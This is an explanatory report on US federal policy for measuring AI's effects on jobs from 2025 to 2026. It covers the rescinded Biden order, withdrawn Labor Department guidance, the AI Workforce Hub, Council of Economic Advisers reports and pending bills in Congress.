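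On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces the text. He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to identify anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct a new policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. He also gave the same advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. He did not ask the CEA for a new report on AI and jobs.

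### The fate of the 2024 documents

The revocation changed very little for the CEA. The order had asked for one report, which the Biden White House had counted as finished nine months earlier. The July 2024 report contains analysis and has no rules for agencies to stop enforcing. It is still available on the archived Biden White House website. The CEA had intended to keep tracking the occupations it labeled potentially AI-vulnerable, but the order never required that, so Trump's appointees could have dropped the work even if he had left the order in force.

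Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* on 28 January that the Labor Department had withdrawn its best practices for employers the week before. The department had also taken down the web page that gathered its AI resources.

Law firms' accounts of what happened to the US Department of Labor's best practices document differ. K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025), dated 31 January, says the department warned that the best practices might be outdated, and notes that they had disappeared from some of their former locations. The warning was probably the general notice that the department put above its old news releases, including the one announcing the best practices, which stayed online. In April, Mintz (2025) still listed the document among those that had not disappeared. Mintz may have found a leftover copy, which would not mean that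 the department still endorsed the advice.

The department's Wage and Hour Division also withdrew its guidance on paying for all hours worked. The division explains in the Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletins* that it issued the guidance under Biden's order, which Trump had revoked. It did not identify anything wrong with the guidance. It gave no date for the withdrawal, but Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) listed the document as removed on 21 February.

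The guide for federal contractors was still online on 31 January, according to K&L Gates, but Cooley found it gone three weeks later. It probably came down in a larger removal of guidance. Hoff (2025), in *Gutted By Trump Executive Order, OFCCP Scrubs Its Website*, reported on 6 February that the contractor office had removed years of guidance after Trump rescinded the 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors, which was the legal basis for much of the office's work.

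Employers' main legal duties did not change. They still owe wages for working time, and federal law still prohibits discriminatory hiring, with or without software. Contractors lost some obligations because Trump had rescinded the 1965 order as well as Biden's. Most of the best practices had no legal backing, so less remained after their withdrawal. They were also the department's only known publication under Biden's order that advised employers on displacement. The displacement-support report appears never to have been public.

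### From the AI Action Plan to the AI Workforce Hub

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In a summary issued the same day, the Department of Labor said it would measure AI's effects on work on an ongoing basis, a task Biden had not assigned to anyone. The department would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, later renamed the AI Workforce Hub, to produce recurring analysis and plan for different scenarios. The plan also called for tracking AI adoption, job creation, displacement and wages.

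Other tasks in the new plan overlapped with those in Biden's order. The plan called for the department to fund rapid retraining for people who lost their jobs to AI, as it later did with its June 2026 grants, and to test new routes into entry-level work. Unlike Biden's order, the department's summary of the plan sets no dates for these "proposed actions".

The hub fell behind schedule. Keith Sonderling, then deputy labor secretary, wrote in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* on 24 November 2025 that the department planned to launch it in January. In late April, Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said only that it would open in "the coming months". He hoped it would become "the central source of truth" on AI and work, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

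By July 2026 the hub had a web page and 41 founding partners. The Department of Labor wrote on the page, *AI Workforce Hub*, that the hub "will be" a research and development lab combining public and private data. The partners include AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, large employers such as Walmart and PepsiCo, and the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. They do not include ADP or Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on data from both. No labor union is on the list either, though Stockton had said in April that unions needed to be "at the table".

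In August, Sonderling, by then acting labor secretary, said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data on how businesses use AI and how they expect adoption to change. Sonderling promised to publish the findings and conceded that "the government does not have the data", much as AEI had argued in 2023.

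As of December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, the hub has no known published findings. The CEA published its first analysis less than five months after Biden's order, but its task was easier because it used existing data. FedScoop reports that the department's Bureau of Labor Statistics is preparing a survey for January 2027, apparently on how many people use AI and how much time they spend on it.

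### The case for company data, and its limits

*Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues for a permanent hub. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, also carries the paper. The paper starts from the disagreement among experts. Some economists expect AI to have modest near-term effects on employment, while other economists and several AI developers warn of large effects within one to five years. If policymakers guess wrong, they could be unprepared for job losses, or a shortage of skilled workers could slow AI adoption. Frequent measurement would let policymakers adjust as evidence arrives.

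The paper's main proposal is to link AI developers' records of what people use their systems for with payroll and hiring companies' records of who gets hired and what they earn. Developers don't know what happens to their users' jobs, and payroll and hiring companies often don't know whether AI is involved. If the hub matched the records by occupation, researchers could see whether hiring or pay changed in occupations where AI use was growing. That would improve on the CEA's exposure score, which relied on Pew's 2023 judgment of what AI might be able to do.

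To improve public data, the foundation also proposed adding questions about AI to the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, and questions about AI spending to an annual business survey. It proposed that a voluntary committee of independent economists analyze the results and publish regular forecasts. The department has pursued the company partnerships, but there is no sign yet of the committee.

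The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that when companies share data voluntarily, the participants may not resemble the wider economy, and companies whose use of AI is hurting workers may decline to take part. The choice of sample can matter a great deal. The gap in young workers' employment was far larger in ADP's data than in the national survey.

The Conference Board, a business research group, adds that better data may not settle whether AI caused a job loss, contributed to it or was just one part of a reorganization. Linked records could show that hiring fell where AI use rose, but a company might have adopted AI and cut hiring for the same reason, such as falling sales.

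Many of the hub's partners sell AI or software that uses it, so they have a commercial interest in what the hub reports. Outside researchers would need to see how the department selected and combined the data before relying on the results.

Government surveys are the obvious check on company data, but fewer people and businesses are responding to those run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which makes the results less precise. In summer 2025, Trump fired the head of BLS, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. Economists across the political spectrum warned that political interference could undermine confidence in the agency.

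### The CEA's publications in 2026

In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which examined whether AI would cause some countries to pull ahead of others, as industrialization had. The July 2024 report, by contrast, had compared American workers with one another.

| | July 2024 report | January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which US workers might AI harm? | Will AI widen differences in growth between countries? |
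| Main comparison | Occupations and groups of workers | Countries |
| Main evidence | O*NET ratings and employment surveys | Other researchers' estimates, plus data on AI investment, performance and adoption |

The CEA reviewed estimates of how much AI could raise GDP, which ranged from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. It then tracked AI investment, performance and adoption, and ranked countries on each. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* gives the CEA's figures for private AI investment in 2024, which were $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China.

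The growth estimates mainly make assumptions about jobs, and the CEA noted that nearly all of them suppose AI can replace human labor only in part. Its analysis largely left out AI that could do every human task, the case in which workers would have the most to lose. One group of researchers estimated US growth at anywhere from 4.7 to 19.5 percent because they did not know whether AI would mostly replace skilled or unskilled workers. The 2024 vulnerability measure was an attempt to answer a similar question for American occupations, but the CEA does not mention it in the introduction or the discussion of growth. Nextgov's account of the report does not describe any breakdown by occupation either.

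The CEA wrote that AI's effects on GDP and the labor force "need constant monitoring", but the three things it proposed to track concern the technology and its use, so a country could lead on all three while workers such as billing clerks lost their jobs.

Pierre Yared, the CEA's acting chair, took a similarly broad view in February. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, had unsettled the stock market with a scenario in which AI made much human labor obsolete and consumer spending fell. Yared said the scenario "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. He argued that AI would either raise production, income and spending or fail to deliver on its promise. His argument covers the economy's total income but not which workers would receive it, and the total can rise while some workers are laid off.

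The 2026 Economic Report of the President came out on 13 April. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) says in its summary that the chapter on AI catalogs the technology's rapid development and "America's global leadership". A separate chapter on work covers the safety net, training, childcare and taxes. The chapter summaries do not connect AI with work or mention the 2024 measure. The White House page for the CEA lists ten items that the council posted from April through October. Their subjects include drug prices, stablecoins and manufacturing, but none is a study of AI and jobs.

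No order or law now in force appears to require the CEA to report on AI and jobs. The council must still produce its annual report under the Employment Act and could cover the subject there.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025 with cosponsors from both parties to make the AI Workforce Hub a legal requirement. Under the text in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), the Labor Secretary would have 90 days to establish the hub, which would have to produce recurring analyses for four years. The bill provides no new money for the hub, so the Labor Department would have to use existing research and training funds.

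The bill is much more specific than Biden's one-sentence instruction to the CEA:

- The Labor Secretary would hold a workshop within 180 days, with experts who disagree about AI's effects and an exercise to challenge BLS's assumptions. A report to Congress would follow within 45 days, and the Secretary would have to publish it the same day.
- The Census Bureau would publish figures on how workers move between jobs in at least 15 occupations, starting within 18 months.
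- The department would publish employment forecasts with ranges that reflect uncertainty about AI's progress.
- Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but would share data on their adoption of AI voluntarily.

The CEA has only a minor role in the bill, as one of several federal bodies the Secretary would have to invite to the first workshop. The continuing work would go to the Labor Department and the statistical agencies, which, unlike the CEA, run the surveys.

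A Senate subcommittee that Banks chairs discussed the bill on 29 July 2026. One witness, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested having employers add workers' occupations to the wage records they already file. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), she wanted to see "which specific jobs are growing or shrinking". The expanded records would also give researchers an alternative to the self-reported occupations that the CEA had to use in 2024.

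Two other bills would also collect data from companies. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the Labor Department would collect and publish what employers volunteer about their use of AI. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require covered employers to report layoffs, hiring and unfilled positions caused by AI, and the department would publish the results every quarter. Data on unfilled positions is important because layoff notices don't show the slowdown in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers.

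Mandatory reporting would reduce the selection problem, but employers would still have to judge whether AI was the reason for a decision. They might also have an incentive to blame something else.

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills as of December 2026. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.
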